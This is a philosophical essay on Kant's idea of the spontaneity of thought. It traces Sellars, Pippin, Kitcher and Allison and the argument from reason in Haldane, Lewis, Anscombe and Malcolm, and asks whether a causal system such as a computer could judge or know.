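Desires alone would not make a thinker's choices more than relatively spontaneous, however complicated its calculations became. O'Shea explains that Sellars first considers an agent who combines desires with factual information, works out several courses of action and takes the one that best fits its desires. This agent may also have a general aim, such as its own happiness, but nature has implanted that aim and the agent uses reason only to find the means to it.

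Sellars then describes an agent whose practical reason has a premise of its own, roughly that each of us should do whatever promotes our common good. He does not try to show that Kant held exactly this premise. Suppose the woman in the cold room could warn her neighbours about the pipes, but would then miss the last train home. She may think "let me warn them, because the common good requires it, although I'll miss my train", or "let me catch my train, although the common good requires me to warn them". She acts for the sake of principle if she warns them because the principle requires it. If she warns them only because she feels sorry for them, she acts on a personal interest, just as she would by leaving. Sellars adds that it is up to her which premise she affirms, so a rational agent can also choose to do wrong.

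Landy, in *Kant and Sellars on the unity of apperception*, describes a related distinction Sellars drew between rules about how something ought to be and rules about what someone ought to do. The rule that a clock ought to chime on the hour is of the first kind, and the rule that its owner ought to wind it is of the second. For Sellars, being a person means being subject to rules of the second kind.

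Sellars's account does not require a person who acts for the sake of principle to be outside the causal order. The principle moves the woman because she has a thought with a very general content, and this thought helps to cause her action. O'Shea therefore argues that an embodied animal that evolved by natural selection could have the whole capacity. If he is right, the automaton falls short because it lacks a certain kind of motive, not because its behaviour is caused, and it is an open question whether some other mechanism could have that motive.

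It is less clear what principles of action have to do with judging that a room is cold. In *Science and Metaphysics* (1968), Sellars mentioned a use of practical reason concerned with "epistemic values", but did not develop it. Merritt suggests that its basic intention might be to seek a system of knowledge. Someone with that intention who gave up a comfortable belief because the evidence was against it would be judging for the sake of principle. This seems the most promising way to extend Sellars's idea from action to judgement.

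O'Shea also points out an apparent circle. Sellars explains what people ought to do in terms of intentions that a community shares, yet he explains what an intention is by its place in a practice that already contains rules about what ought to be. Sellars met the same difficulty in his theory of knowledge and replied that each generation inherits its norms, and that evolution presumably explains how animals capable of such thinking arose. O'Shea thinks a similar reply works for action. It would explain how our ancestors came to have norms, but would leave open whether a system with a different history could have them.

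### Did Sellars reduce persons to mechanisms?

Some critics have read the address as if it ended with the automaton. According to O'Shea, Valaris's *Spontaneity and Cognitive Agency* (2013) presents Sellars as championing the view that our spontaneity is only relative. O'Shea replies that Sellars intended the opposite, both as an interpretation of Kant and as his own view. The automaton results from considering the understanding on its own, without purposes. One can likewise study a coin's shape and ignore its metal without believing that the shape could exist without any metal.

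Sellars's text supports O'Shea. Near the end, Sellars writes that in pure apperception, the awareness expressed by "I think", we are conscious of ourselves as autonomous rational beings. Earlier he had said that this awareness might reveal no more than relative spontaneity. The two statements fit together if the earlier one describes theoretical thinking in isolation and the later one describes a whole person. Sellars added that, for Kant, this consciousness of autonomy might be an illusion, since we cannot prove that we are autonomous in ourselves. O'Shea admits that Sellars did not make his intentions very clear.

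O'Shea also defends Sellars against Ameriks, who said that Sellars "surely goes too far" in connecting Kant with materialism. On O'Shea's account, Sellars was describing how we can use Kant's argument, not what Kant believed. Ameriks's reading has some support, because Sellars wrote that the argument opens the way "for him", meaning Kant, to identify the self we experience with a composite physical object. But Sellars also wrote in the same address that Kant opted for a dualistic model, so O'Shea's reading is better.

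Merritt traces both sides of the later dispute over Kant's spontaneity to Sellars's address. Kitcher's early work developed its functionalism, while Allison and Pippin took up its suggestion that spontaneity concerns norms and purposes. Pippin used this suggestion against Sellars's own proposal, arguing that a thinking being could not be a causal system.

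## Pippin's argument that a causal system makes no knowledge claims

Robert Pippin, an American philosopher who has written mainly on Hegel and modern culture, first published *Kant on the Spontaneity of Mind* in 1987 and reprinted it in a 1997 collection of his essays. According to his curriculum vitae (2025), it was selected in 2013 as one of the 22 best articles in the forty-year history of the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*. Pippin opens by complaining that Kant constantly refers to "the mind" but few interpreters have asked what he meant by it. He counts two articles by Sellars among the exceptions, and Maraguat considers the essay mostly a discussion of one of them, the 1970 address.

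Pippin says that the relative spontaneity Sellars allowed to thinkers "will not do". He accepts Kant's view that nobody can know what a thinker is in itself, but believes that Kant's theory of knowledge still rules out one answer. Kolb (1999), in *Modernity's Self-Justification*, a review of the collection, quotes the conclusion that "a thinker cannot really be a causal system, whatever the system is made of". The argument therefore applies to brains and computers, and it would also apply to an immaterial soul if each of the soul's states caused the next.

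### What a knower has to do

Pippin's argument depends on his interpretation of apperception. He reads Kant as requiring that a single thinker combine her own representations and be able to become aware of the rule by which she combines them. When the woman in the cold room hears a bang, sees the curtain move and feels a draught, she combines these in the thought that the window has blown open. If asked, she can say that this is what she takes to have happened.

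A thinker does not have to watch herself thinking. Maraguat gives the example of an employee who believes that his boss dislikes him. He is thinking about his boss, but because he believes this rather than merely having the words in his head, he can go on to say that he is the one who believes it. In *Hegel's Idealism* (1989), which Kolb quotes, Pippin allows that this awareness of oneself may always remain implicit, "evinced only by what else S can and would do", where S is anyone who claims to know something.

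### The steps of the argument

Pippin applies this to the knowledge that one event caused another. His argument, as Maraguat reports it, goes roughly as follows:

1. To know that one event caused another, a person must take the sequence to be causal, and she must be able to decide that it is not.
2. In taking the sequence to be causal, she makes a claim, and she has to answer for it.
3. If its input pushes a system into a state, the system makes no claim by being in that state, even if the state is true.
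4. Therefore, nobody can regard a person who knows that one event caused another as part of the causal order that she is judging.

The wind blows a window open at nine o'clock, a lamp goes out at a quarter past, and by ten the room is cold. The woman perceives these events in order. To know that the open window made the room cold, she has to treat the window as a cause and the lamp as a coincidence. She could not do this if she had to treat every sequence as causal. Having decided, she owes an answer to anyone who disagrees, such as a neighbour who says that the heating failed at half past nine. Ellis separates two senses in which a thought is mine: I am its source, and I am accountable for it, which is the sense Premise 2 concerns.

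Pippin grants that something might push a person into representing a sequence as causal, but denies that she would then be judging. He also grants that the states of a causal system can have truth conditions, meaning that the world can match them or not. A thermometer that shows 12 degrees in a room at 12 degrees is correct. But false judgements are judgements too, so a match with the world cannot be what makes a state a judgement.

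Pippin's main example is someone whose surroundings cause her to represent an event A, an event B, and that A caused B. All three representations may be accurate. Pippin argues that the third is still not intelligibly connected to the other two unless she takes its A and B to be the events she experienced separately, and takes it to make a claim about them. One could compare three slips of paper that a draught has blown into a drawer, reading "the window blew open", "the room got cold" and "the open window made the room cold". All three are true, but nobody would say that the drawer knows why the room is cold.

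The argument so far concerns how one can regard a knower, but Pippin also draws a conclusion about what knowers are. Kant had left open, in the passage about "higher and more remote efficient causes", whether the freedom of reason might turn out to be nature after all, and Pippin argues that he should not have. In his view, if we were causal systems even as we are in ourselves, our beliefs and judgements "would not be epistemic claims", or claims to knowledge, even if they corresponded to reality. A person could then have only true beliefs about the window and the room without claiming to know anything about them.

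### Kitcher on the unity of the mind

Pippin used the example of A and B against an interpretation that Patricia Kitcher had published in 1982. Ellis quotes her view that Kant's account of judgement closely resembles that of contemporary functionalists. On this reading, a mind is unified by the way the contents of its states depend on one another. For example, representations of red and of a ball combine according to a rule to produce the judgement that the ball is red. The judgement's content depends on theirs, and this dependence makes all three states belong to one mind. Kitcher thought Kant had improved on Hume by holding that the mind organises its perceptions by rules for forming judgements rather than merely by habit.

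Pippin objected that a person's states can depend on one another in this way without her taking any of them to bear on the others. In his view, what matters is that she takes one representation to stand in a certain relation to the rest. Henry Allison made the same objection. He held that to judge is to take something as a such-and-such, and that in doing so the mind "must also be conscious of what it is doing".

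This is a good objection to the claim that dependence alone is enough for judgement. The total in a spreadsheet depends on the entries, but the spreadsheet does not take anything to be so. However, functionalists can also require that the woman represent the draught as evidence that the window is open, and that she give up this conclusion if the draught turns out to come from a fan. Taking one thing as evidence for another would then be a further role that states can play in a system. Pippin's example does not rule this out, because the three representations in it have no joint effect.

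Kitcher later moved closer to Pippin. In *Arguing for Apperception*, a chapter of *Kant's Thinker* (2011), she says that the cognition Kant investigates requires people to recognise their grounds as grounds. Kant allowed that an ox can tell its stall from other things by the door, but denied that it recognises the door as the difference. A person who calls a fruit an orange can mention its colour if asked why she groups it with other oranges. Kitcher thinks that human beings are capable of this kind of cognition, but not that all cognition is like this.

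She accepted this requirement but did not accept that thinking is free of earlier causes. McLear reports an objection from the same book, in which someone believes "if p then q" and "p" and concludes "q". If the judgement "q" were an entirely new beginning, that person could not regard it as depending on the other two beliefs, and it would not be a conclusion from them. McLear answers that the new beginning is instead the act of taking the two premises as the basis for "q".

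His answer saves the link between premises and conclusion, but the same question arises about the act of taking the premises as a basis for the conclusion. The woman ought to take them as a basis for "q" and not for some unrelated statement, so what she takes to follow has to depend on what she already believes. It is hard to see how it could if none of her earlier states helped to produce it. A defender of absolute spontaneity can say the premises guide the act as grounds rather than causes. That may be possible, but the defender would need to explain how a ground can make a difference to someone's thinking without causing anything.

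### Whether "pushed" means more than "caused"

The argument depends mainly on premise 3, and the word "pushed" makes that premise look more secure than it is. Suppose a man has an electrode in his brain that makes him treat any two successive events as cause and effect. When the lamp goes out and the room gets cold, he represents the lamp as the cause. He would also represent the window as the cause, and be right by luck. Nothing he could discover would change his mind. The woman feels the draught, checks that the radiator is still hot, closes the window and finds that the room warms up. These steps lead her to judge that the window was responsible. If the room had stayed cold, they would have led her to look for another cause.

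Both judgements can have a complete causal history, but only the man is pushed in a sense that plainly prevents him from making a claim. His state does not depend on any capacity to weigh evidence. If "pushed" means this, premise 3 is true and supports independence from the input, the requirement that the succession of events alone not fix what a knower concludes. But many causal systems have this independence, including the thermostat with two switching points.

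If "pushed" means only "caused", premise 3 covers every causal system, but it then asserts what Sellars denied without arguing for it. The premise would then support independence from all prior causes, but the electrode example does nothing to establish the premise on this reading. Even McLear, who shares Pippin's view that Kant took thought to be absolutely spontaneous, acknowledges a similar gap in one reading of one of Kant's arguments. He says it is not clear, without further argument, why an assent could not both have natural causes and rest on rational grounds.

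The same ambiguity appears in the sentence that leads up to Pippin's conclusion that a thinker cannot be a causal system. He rests the conclusion on the condition that conceptualising what the senses provide is at some stage "causally independent" of receiving it and of "any initial causal-series processing". "Independent" presumably means that the reception and the first processing influence the result without settling it, because a judgement that the window had no influence on would tell us nothing about the window. But Sellars's computer meets that condition, because its stored records and rules help to settle what it concludes. To exclude the computer, Pippin would have to require independence from every stage of causal processing, including the later ones.

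A defender might reply that the woman's checking does not help, because the draught caused her to feel cold, the feeling caused her to check the radiator, and so on, like a push passed along a row of levers. That is true of levers, which only pass on what they receive, but each of the woman's steps can change the outcome, since it might turn up something that makes her drop the idea. Pippin could still insist that such a process is not enough for a claim. He would then need to identify what is missing, and could no longer answer merely that the process has causes.

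Pippin's own remarks make this argument harder to defend. If a person's awareness of what she is doing can remain implicit, and shows only in what else she can and would do, then a causal system with the same abilities seems to meet the requirement. Kolb warns that "taking" could then become an outside observer's interpretation of physical behaviour, which does not fit well with Pippin's emphasis on self-conscious thinkers who give themselves their norms.

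The words "able to decide" in premise 1 are similarly ambiguous. They could mean that the woman has a general ability to distinguish causes from coincidences, which she exercises when she dismisses the lamp. She can have this ability even if causes determine how she uses it on each occasion. On this reading, the premise supports only independence from the input, because events can occur in the same order whether or not one causes the other. Alternatively, "able" could mean that with exactly the same evidence, memories and brain state, she might have blamed the lamp. That would require independence from all prior causes, or at least from causes that leave only one outcome possible. But knowledge does not seem to require this second kind of ability. If she might have blamed the lamp despite having all the evidence against it, she would be a less reliable judge of causes.

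Premise 2 supports independence of description, since a physiologist's record would include neither the word "mistaken" nor the fact that she owes her neighbour an answer. Pippin needs the stronger claim that accountability requires her to be the source of the judgement in a sense that excludes earlier causes. People do not ordinarily think accountability requires this. A doctor has to defend her diagnosis even if everyone knows which teachers and textbooks led her to it.

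### From a description to a thing

Maraguat mainly criticises Pippin's step from how we must describe knowers to what knowers are. He points out that Sellars agreed with Pippin about the description. Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* that when we call an experience a case of seeing that something is so, we describe the experience, and we also attribute a claim to it and endorse that claim. Maraguat finds it ironic that Pippin explains Kant in such Sellarsian terms in order to refute Sellars. Pippin and Sellars disagree only about whether something that fits the description could also be a causal system.

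As with the engineer's account of a computer, leaving something out of a description is no evidence that the thing lacks it. A chemist's report on a ten-pound note mentions fibres and ink but not value, and the note is still worth ten pounds. Maraguat thinks that Pippin infers a fact about the nature of thinkers from how we have to describe their thinking, and that this goes against Kant's criticism of the paralogisms. Premise 4 is about regarding someone as a knower, so it supports at most independence in how we describe the knower, but the conclusion that causal systems make no knowledge claims requires independence from all prior causes.

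The banknote is an imperfect parallel, because people give it its value. Maraguat considers a similar case, a marked metal disc beside a road, which can represent something only because beings with minds have given it that role. He therefore suggests that Pippin relies on an unstated intuition about what a system can do *by itself*. On this view, judging is something like acting for a purpose, since whoever judges aims to get things right. A system that contains only ordinary causes has no aims by itself, so it cannot judge. Maraguat finds the same conviction in the philosopher John Searle's arguments against the claim that computers have thoughts about things.

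Maraguat accepts that judging has a purpose, but holds that causal systems can act for purposes. He appeals to the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), where Kant argues that we cannot help judging the organs of a living thing as if they worked towards an end, even though ordinary causal laws govern them. Maraguat asks why we should not extend this to human thought.

One difficulty is that Kant treats purposes in nature as "regulative": we use them to guide our investigation, not to describe nature as it is in itself. On this view, an eye has a purpose only from the standpoint of someone who judges that it has one. If the woman's judging had a purpose only in this sense, it would depend on another judge, whose judging would also need a purpose. Maraguat can avoid the difficulty by claiming that some causal systems really have purposes, but he would then need an account of purposes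 that goes beyond Kant's.

Maraguat also argues that Pippin offers a false choice, in which either the subject unifies her experience, or past experience and the structure of her mind unify it and she contributes nothing. He cites Sellars's computer as a third possibility. Other causes set the computer going, but it organises its data into meaningful units that the input did not contain. This shows that a caused system can contribute to a result. It is less clear that the units mean anything to the computer. Someone who compares the computer with the disc by the road will say that its makers and users supply the meaning, and the example does not refute them.

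Pippin is more cautious in *Hegel's Idealism* (1989). According to Maraguat, he says there only that the spontaneity of the understanding is a feature of thought that we cannot describe as empirically grounded, that is, as caused. This is independence of description, which Sellars could have accepted. The change may not be a retreat, since a note in the book refers readers to the 1987 essay, and the essay's 1997 reprint still contains the strong conclusion. Kolb also quotes a passage from the book in which Pippin makes the stronger claim, calling spontaneity "logically and causally independent" of what is given to the mind.

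Kolb notices a further tension in the 1997 collection. When Pippin discusses freedom of action there, he favours compatibilism, the view that an action can be free even though it has causes. He reads Hegel as asking what reasons justify an action, not what caused it. If an action can be free in this way, it is not obvious why a judgement cannot be. Pippin could answer that judging and acting involve different kinds of freedom, but Kolb remarks that Pippin repeatedly ties the two together.

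Kolb thinks it more likely that Pippin has in mind something like Sellars's distinction between two ways of talking. In one we explain events by their causes, and in the other we classify some of the same events as claims and ask what justifies them. Pippin's denial in the collection that spontaneity is a distinct "spiritual" fact supports this interpretation. But Kolb adds that it distorts the statement that a thinker cannot really be a causal system. Brain events could then be knowledge claims, and the statement would mean only that causal language does not describe them as such. This version of the argument is much more plausible, but it does not rule out that causal systems can judge.

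### Allison and the first-person view

Allison (1989), in *Kant's Refutation of Materialism*, made a related argument. Despite its title, Allison agrees that Kant ruled out any proof that thinkers are not material. For a time Kant had inferred from the spontaneity of thought that the thinker is transcendentally free. By the mid-1770s, according to Allison, he had given up this inference and distinguished the "logical freedom" of acts of thought from the transcendental freedom of acts of will. Allison concedes that this helps Sellars and Kitcher, who want to separate Kant's theory of knowledge from his claims about things in themselves and combine it with a materialist theory of mind.

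Allison argues against them that a thinker cannot conceive of her own thinking as merely the effect of causes. McLear quotes Allison's contrast between "arriving at one's belief that p by the correct causal route" and "taking or recognizing these prior beliefs as warranting the belief that p". The woman can think of many of her beliefs in the first way. She may believe, for instance, that draughts cause illness because her grandmother always said so. But while she is working out why the room is cold, she has to ask what the draught and the hot radiator are evidence for. A neuroscientist's forecast that her brain will soon settle on the window as the cause would not answer her question, unless she treated the forecast as further evidence and judged how strong it was.

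McLear thinks the contrast is badly drawn. If using the intellect is exercising a causal power, as he thinks Kant held, then recognising that one belief warrants another is part of the correct causal route to the second belief, and a person who has not recognised this has not reached it by that route. McLear does not conclude that natural causes could produce this recognition, but his criticism shows that a belief can have causes even when the thinker takes it to have good grounds.

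Ellis restates an argument of Pippin's that also starts from the thinker's own point of view. Suppose I think "I am caused to judge that the window is open". To think this, I must decide that the causal explanation is correct, so I exercise the capacity that the explanation was supposed to cover. Ellis sees that this may prove too little, because I might have to regard my judgement as independent of causes even though it is not, just as a straight stick in water has to look bent to me.

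He answers that a causal account misplaces awareness. A ball that breaks a pane of glass conforms to the laws of mechanics without being aware of them, whereas a person who judges acts from a rule of which she is conscious. Ellis thinks that on a causal account this awareness could only accompany the process and would not be part of the judging itself. But a functionalist can hold that the person's awareness of the rule is one of the causes of her conclusion, and that without it she would not have been judging. Ellis would have to show why awareness cannot play this role. Goodman, in a review of *Brains, Buddhas, and Believing*, adds that one can say without contradiction that causes led one to the accurate conclusion that there is no Kantian spontaneity.

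Allison's argument therefore seems to limit how we can view our own thinking, not what the facts about it can be. This fits his view that spontaneity belongs to how we must conceive of thinking. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard is even less concerned with the facts. She holds that a person who deliberates must do so as if she were free, whether or not determinism is true. McLear disagrees. He thinks that if determinism were the whole truth, we would go through the motions of deliberating like Kant's turnspit. He holds that we can reasonably believe in our freedom only if we do not know that it is impossible.

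We can infer the facts from the limit on the first-person view only if whatever a thinker must assume about her own thinking is true. But people have to make many assumptions while they are doing something, and some of these may be false. A chess player, for example, has to treat her next move as undecided while she is choosing it, even if a friend who knows her habits has already written it down correctly. She cannot give up that assumption and go on choosing, but it gives her friend no reason to doubt the prediction.

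The limit also applies only to a person's view of her own current thinking. The woman can investigate the causes of her neighbour's judgement about the heating, or of her own judgements last week. An engineer who treats a computer as a causal system also looks at it from outside. Allison's argument concerns how a thinker must conceive of herself, not which things are thinkers, so it gives the engineer no reason to deny that the computer thinks.

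## The argument that fully caused thought defeats itself

Allison's argument limits how a thinker can conceive of her own thinking. A much older argument is directed against the claim that all thoughts, including other people's, have causes. If that claim is true, causes also produced the claim itself, so according to the argument, neither the person making it nor the listeners have any reason to believe it.

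### From Epicurus to Haldane

Epicurus said that someone who believes that everything happens by necessity cannot criticise a person who denies it, because on his own view the denial also happens by necessity. Karl Popper quotes this saying in *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism* and notes that it is an argument against determinism, not materialism.

A determinist can answer this fairly easily. Criticism sometimes changes people's minds, whereas shouting at the rain does not stop it, so he can criticise his opponent in the hope of helping to cause a better opinion. An assertion also does not become false because someone had to make it. To show that determinists undermine themselves, Epicurus would need the further premise that nobody holds an opinion for a reason if necessity produced it.

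The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane used a similar premise to argue against materialism. In *Possible Worlds and Other Essays*, Haldane (1927) asked whether anything of him would survive his death. He knew how much his mind depended on his brain, because blows on the head, fever, anaesthetics and lack of oxygen had all made him unconscious. But if his mental processes were "determined wholly by the motions of atoms in my brain", he wrote, he had no reason to think his beliefs true, and therefore no reason to think that his brain consisted of atoms. Such beliefs "may be sound chemically, but that does not make them sound logically." To avoid undermining his own reasoning, he concluded that matter does not wholly determine mind.

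Chemistry alone does not make a belief logical, but that does not show that a process cannot be both chemical and logical. Haldane ruled this out in 1932, in a sentence that Popper quotes, saying that opinions that result from chemical processes "are determined by the laws of chemistry, not of logic". He gave no argument that opinions determined by the laws of chemistry cannot also be determined by the laws of logic.

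Haldane later became a materialist. In *Why I am a Materialist* (1940), he recalled his old worry that nothing guaranteed the logic of thoughts that obeyed physical laws, and credited Friedrich Engels, Lenin and recent science with removing his difficulties. He described an experiment in which an electrode on the auditory part of a cat's brain was connected through an amplifier to a loudspeaker, which reproduced the sounds the cat was hearing. He took this as evidence that brains can copy features of the outside world. Copying a sound is different from drawing a conclusion, however, and Victor Reppert, an American defender of the argument, remarks in *Haldane vs. Haldane* (2023) that the essay does not rebut what Haldane argued in 1927.

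Haldane withdrew his 1932 claim in 1954, in "I Repent an Error". According to a summary that Reppert quotes, Haldane's reason was that computers obey the laws of physics and also conform fully to the laws of logic, so a brain could do both too. This refutes the 1932 claim, as Popper agreed. It shows only that physical causation and logical order are compatible, not that a computer has reasons for its results.

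Popper thought a revised version of the argument survived. A faulty computer obeys the laws of physics as strictly as a working one, which raises the question of what standard makes its wrong sums wrong. The materialist in Popper's dialogue answers that the standards are those nearly all logicians are disposed to accept. His opponent asks whether logicians accept these standards because they are valid, or whether the standards are valid because logicians accept them. Popper concluded that materialism may be true, but that materialists cannot claim rational argument supports it.

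Popper's question is a good objection to anyone who thinks validity is only a habit of human brains. But one can hold both that causes produce every thought and that an invalid inference would still be invalid even if everyone accepted it. The question therefore supports only independence of description.

### Lewis and Anscombe, 1947 and 1948

C. S. Lewis quoted Haldane's 1927 argument in the first edition of *Miracles* (1947), where he attacked naturalism, the view that nothing exists except nature, a single system in which every event results from other events. Lewis relied on the rule, which Smilde quotes, that no thought is valid if irrational causes can fully explain it. If naturalism is true, Lewis argued, all thoughts ultimately have such causes, including the thoughts that lead people to naturalism. Naturalism would then be a proof that there are no proofs, which he called nonsense.

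The rule seems plausible because people often apply something like it. For example, if a doctor learns that a patient's fever caused his belief that the nurses are poisoning him, she stops treating the belief as evidence against them.

Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Lewis at the Socratic Club in Oxford on 2 February 1948. She also thought naturalism of this kind untenable, but she considered his argument against it faulty. He had called all natural causes "irrational", when most are merely non-rational. A doctor who finds that a patient has a fever has reason to doubt the patient's beliefs, because fever is known to cause unreasonable ones. Finding nerve impulses gives no such reason, because they accompany sensible beliefs as well as mad ones. Anscombe also asked what Lewis meant by doubting whether any reasoning was valid. People explain the difference between valid and invalid reasoning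 by pointing to examples of each, and naturalism does not prevent them from doing so.

Her other main criticism concerned the words "why", "because" and "explanation". Reppert (1998), in *The Argument from Reason*, quotes her complaint that Lewis treated "the explanation" as one thing, so that once someone supplies it, nothing is left to explain. If someone asks the woman in the cold room why she thinks the pipes may freeze, she will mention the temperature and the forecast. A neurologist's description of what happened in her brain would answer a different question, so it need not compete with her answer.

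Anscombe concluded that if a man's reasons are good, and really are his, then "his thought is rational, whatever causal statement can be made about him". This allows a thought to be rational even if neurology explains it, but the answer works only if she can explain what makes a reason really his. A juror might know that the fingerprints match but vote to convict because he dislikes the defendant's face. He has a good reason to convict but does not convict for that reason. The obvious explanation is that his dislike caused his vote and the fingerprint evidence did not. If that is correct, asking for someone's grounds does involve asking about causes.

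### The revision of 1960

Lewis accepted her points about "irrational" and "valid" in a note published with her paper. For the paperback edition of 1960, Smilde reports, he replaced the last ten paragraphs of the chapter with twenty-five new ones and changed its title from "The Self-Contradiction of the Naturalist" to "The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism". He now granted that a belief can have both causes and grounds, and asked what the grounds have to do with anyone's coming to hold it. His argument can take this form:

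1. A person knows something by inference only if she believes it because she sees that her grounds support it.
2. If naturalism is true, earlier events fully cause every belief.
3. If earlier events fully cause a belief, it would have arisen whether or not there were grounds for it.
4. If a belief would have arisen whether or not there were grounds for it, the person does not believe it because she sees that her grounds support it.
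5. Therefore, if naturalism is true, nobody knows anything by inference.

Naturalists rely on inference to support naturalism, so they would lose their case for it. Premise 3 is the crucial step. Lewis asked how a mere lack of logical grounds could stop a belief from occurring if its causes are all in place.

Smilde thinks the revision changed the argument's purpose as well as its wording. In the first version, Lewis argued that naturalism leads to general scepticism. This does not give a naturalist much to worry about, since everyone in the debate trusts reasoning enough to engage in it. In the second version, Lewis takes it as a fact that people reason and asks what could explain this. A naturalist therefore cannot reply merely that people do reason, because Lewis agrees.

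In 1981 Anscombe wrote that the new chapter was a real improvement and showed more awareness of how deep the problem was, but she still found much to criticise. Lewis had not explored his idea of an act of knowing determined solely by what is known. She also thought no one had yet answered his question about how the grounds of a belief are connected to its actual occurrence. Her verdict seems right, and it also exposes a gap in her own 1948 reply, which had distinguished the question of a belief's grounds from the question of why it occurs without connecting them.

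### Does one complete explanation exclude another?

Premise 3 gets much of its appeal from the thought that a complete causal explanation leaves no role for reasons. The American philosopher Norman Malcolm developed this thought in detail in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968). He imagined a complete neurophysiological theory that could explain and predict every human movement, except those caused by outside forces, without mentioning anyone's purposes. He called the view that such a theory is true of people "mechanism".

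The wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder to get it. We ordinarily explain this by saying that he wants the hat and believes he needs the ladder to reach it. A neurophysiologist would instead say that any organism with structure *S* in neural state *q* makes movement *m*, and that the man had that structure and was in that state. Her law might have been false, but Malcolm argued that the principle behind the ordinary explanation could not be, because if nothing deterred the man and he still stayed on the ground, he did not really want his hat back. He concluded that no neural law can underlie this principle in the way that a chemical change in the tissues might underlie the link between going without food and feeling hungry.

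Malcolm inferred that the two explanations compete. If the man's neural states are enough to produce the climb, then "he would have moved as he did regardless of his desire or intention". The same would be true of every other movement. Malcolm thought it made no sense to suppose that people have intentions that never affect what they do, so if mechanism is true, nobody has any intentions. But people cannot state something without intending to, so nobody could then state that mechanism is true, or have grounds for stating it.

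Malcolm compared asserting mechanism to saying "I am unconscious". A man who says this refutes himself by speaking, but a friend can say it about him without absurdity. Similarly, Malcolm argued, nobody can consistently assert mechanism unless he makes an exception of himself. He did not conclude that mechanism is false, since the universe might have contained only organisms of which it was true. So even if his argument works, it shows something about asserting mechanism, not about how human bodies operate. He also admitted in a postscript that he had not really proved that the two explanations exclude each other.

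The weak point in Malcolm's argument is the step from "the neural states were enough" to "the intention was not needed", which assumes that the man's brain would have been in the same state without the intention. Suppose a lift alarm sounds when the load exceeds 300 kilograms, and a fourth passenger sets it off by getting in. The total load is enough to set off the alarm, but it does not follow that the alarm would have sounded without the fourth passenger, because the load would then have been smaller. Similarly, if the man had not wanted his hat, his brain would presumably have been in a different state, and he would not have climbed.

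Jaegwon Kim later defended a more careful principle, that no event has two explanations that are both complete and independent of each other. This allows both the passenger and the load to explain the alarm, because the load depends on the passenger. A similar relation between the man's intention and his neural states would satisfy Kim's principle.

Malcolm considered several ways of connecting the two. One is to say that the intention is a neural state, but he thought this meaningless, since nobody could discover that an intention was located in the brain. Another is to say that the neural state causes both the intention and the climb. He objected that the link between intention and climb would then be accidental, so people might always do the opposite of what they intended.

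However, a materialist can deny that the man would have climbed anyway simply by holding that he could not have lacked the intention while everything physical stayed the same. Philosophers call this kind of dependence "supervenience", and Reppert includes it among the commitments of materialism. Malcolm's premise about sufficient causes does not refute it. Supervenience removes Malcolm's reason for thinking that the intention made no difference. It does not show that the intention helps to produce the climb, since a shadow also depends on the object that casts it without affecting what that object does.

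Daniel Dennett rejected the assumption that an explanation that doesn't mention purposes competes with one that does. In a passage that Reppert quotes, he said that psychology must not explain intelligence in terms of intelligence, for instance by putting "clever homunculi" at the controls of the nervous system. An explanation whose parts were all intelligent would leave intelligence unexplained. On Dennett's view, a neurophysiologist who explains purposes without assuming any is not denying that people have them, just as a baker who explains why dough rises by describing yeast and gas is not denying that it rises.

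### Would the belief have arisen anyway?

Lewis's premise 3 concerns grounds, not intentions, so it needs a separate test. Suppose someone installs a frost alarm in the cold room. A lamp marked "pipes may freeze" lights only if one sensor reads below 3 degrees and another shows that the temperature is falling. One night the lamp lights, and an engineer traces every current that caused it to light. This causal explanation is complete, and it is also true that the lamp would not have lit in a warm room, because the currents would have been different. If the switch had jammed, the lamp would have been on at any temperature. The lamp's behaviour is fully caused in both cases, but it depends on the conditions that make frost likely only when the switch works.

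Premise 3 is therefore false as a general rule. Whether a state would have arisen without grounds depends on which causes produced it, not on whether the list of its causes is complete. This also explains why Lewis's examples are persuasive. Fever tends to sustain a patient's suspicion however kind the nurses are, much as the jammed switch keeps the lamp on.

Premise 4 has a weakness too. The woman may read the thermometer and so judge that the room is cold, even though a friend would have told her if she had not looked. She would have believed it anyway, but she still believes it on the basis of what she read.

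Logical support needs a slightly different test, because "if p then q" and "p" support "q" whatever the circumstances, so we can't remove the support. We can instead change the premises and ask whether a person who believed only "if p then q" would still conclude "q". A mechanism passes this test if it produces the conclusion from both premises together but not from one alone, as ordinary computers do.

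Selection can replace the engineer. Animals that fled only when there were signs of a predator would waste less effort than those that fled at random, and would survive more often than those that never fled. Popper objected that usefulness is not validity. A useful theory can validly yield a conclusion as useless as "1 = 1", so a valid inference need not be a useful one. That is correct, but natural selection can preserve a general ability even if some uses of it are pointless, just as it preserves legs although people sometimes walk in circles. (Alvin Plantinga's evolutionary argument asks whether unguided evolution would make our faculties reliable, not whether a belief must be independent of causes.)

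Lewis had considered the appeal to natural selection and rejected it. He held that improving an animal's responses to stimuli, however much, would not turn them into insight. The frost alarm supports him to some extent. Whether its lamp lights depends on the right conditions, but the alarm does not judge anything to be true, and it does not see that a falling temperature is a reason to expect frost.

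A defender of Lewis can therefore give up premise 3 and rely on premise 1, which requires the thinker to see the support. But that requirement does not rule out causes either, because seeing the support may be one of the causes of the conclusion. A functionalist can give Ellis the same reply. Lewis would have to show that nothing could cause such seeing, and he cannot assume this in an argument meant to prove it.

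### Reppert's answer and a recent restatement

Reppert's *Two ways of criticizing the AFR* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of reply to the argument from reason (AFR). Anscombe replies that reasons are not causes, so the causes of a belief do not affect whether it is rational. The later Haldane replies that a reason can be an ordinary physical cause. The two replies are hard to reconcile, and Reppert's 1998 work is directed mainly at the second.

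He grants that one event can have several explanations, but asks what makes them compatible. Sometimes structure makes them compatible. A physicist can describe a round peg entering a round hole without using the word "peg", yet the positions of the particles guarantee that the peg fits. Similarly, the positions of all the bricks guarantee that there is a wall. In other cases convention makes them compatible, as when a banknote has value or a button replaces a missing pawn in chess.

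Reppert thinks computers are like the banknote. They follow logic because reasoners built them to, and he quotes William Hasker's remark that a computer is no more an independent source of rational thought than a television set is of news. If Reppert is right, Haldane's example does not help materialists, because it presupposes the human reasoning they have to explain. He adds that conventions do not affect what a thing physically does. A baseball from a famous game may be worth more than another ball, but it does not break a window any more easily. So if the content of a belief were only a matter of convention, that content could not help produce further beliefs. Like Kim, he thinks Donald Davidson's theory of mind has a similar defect.

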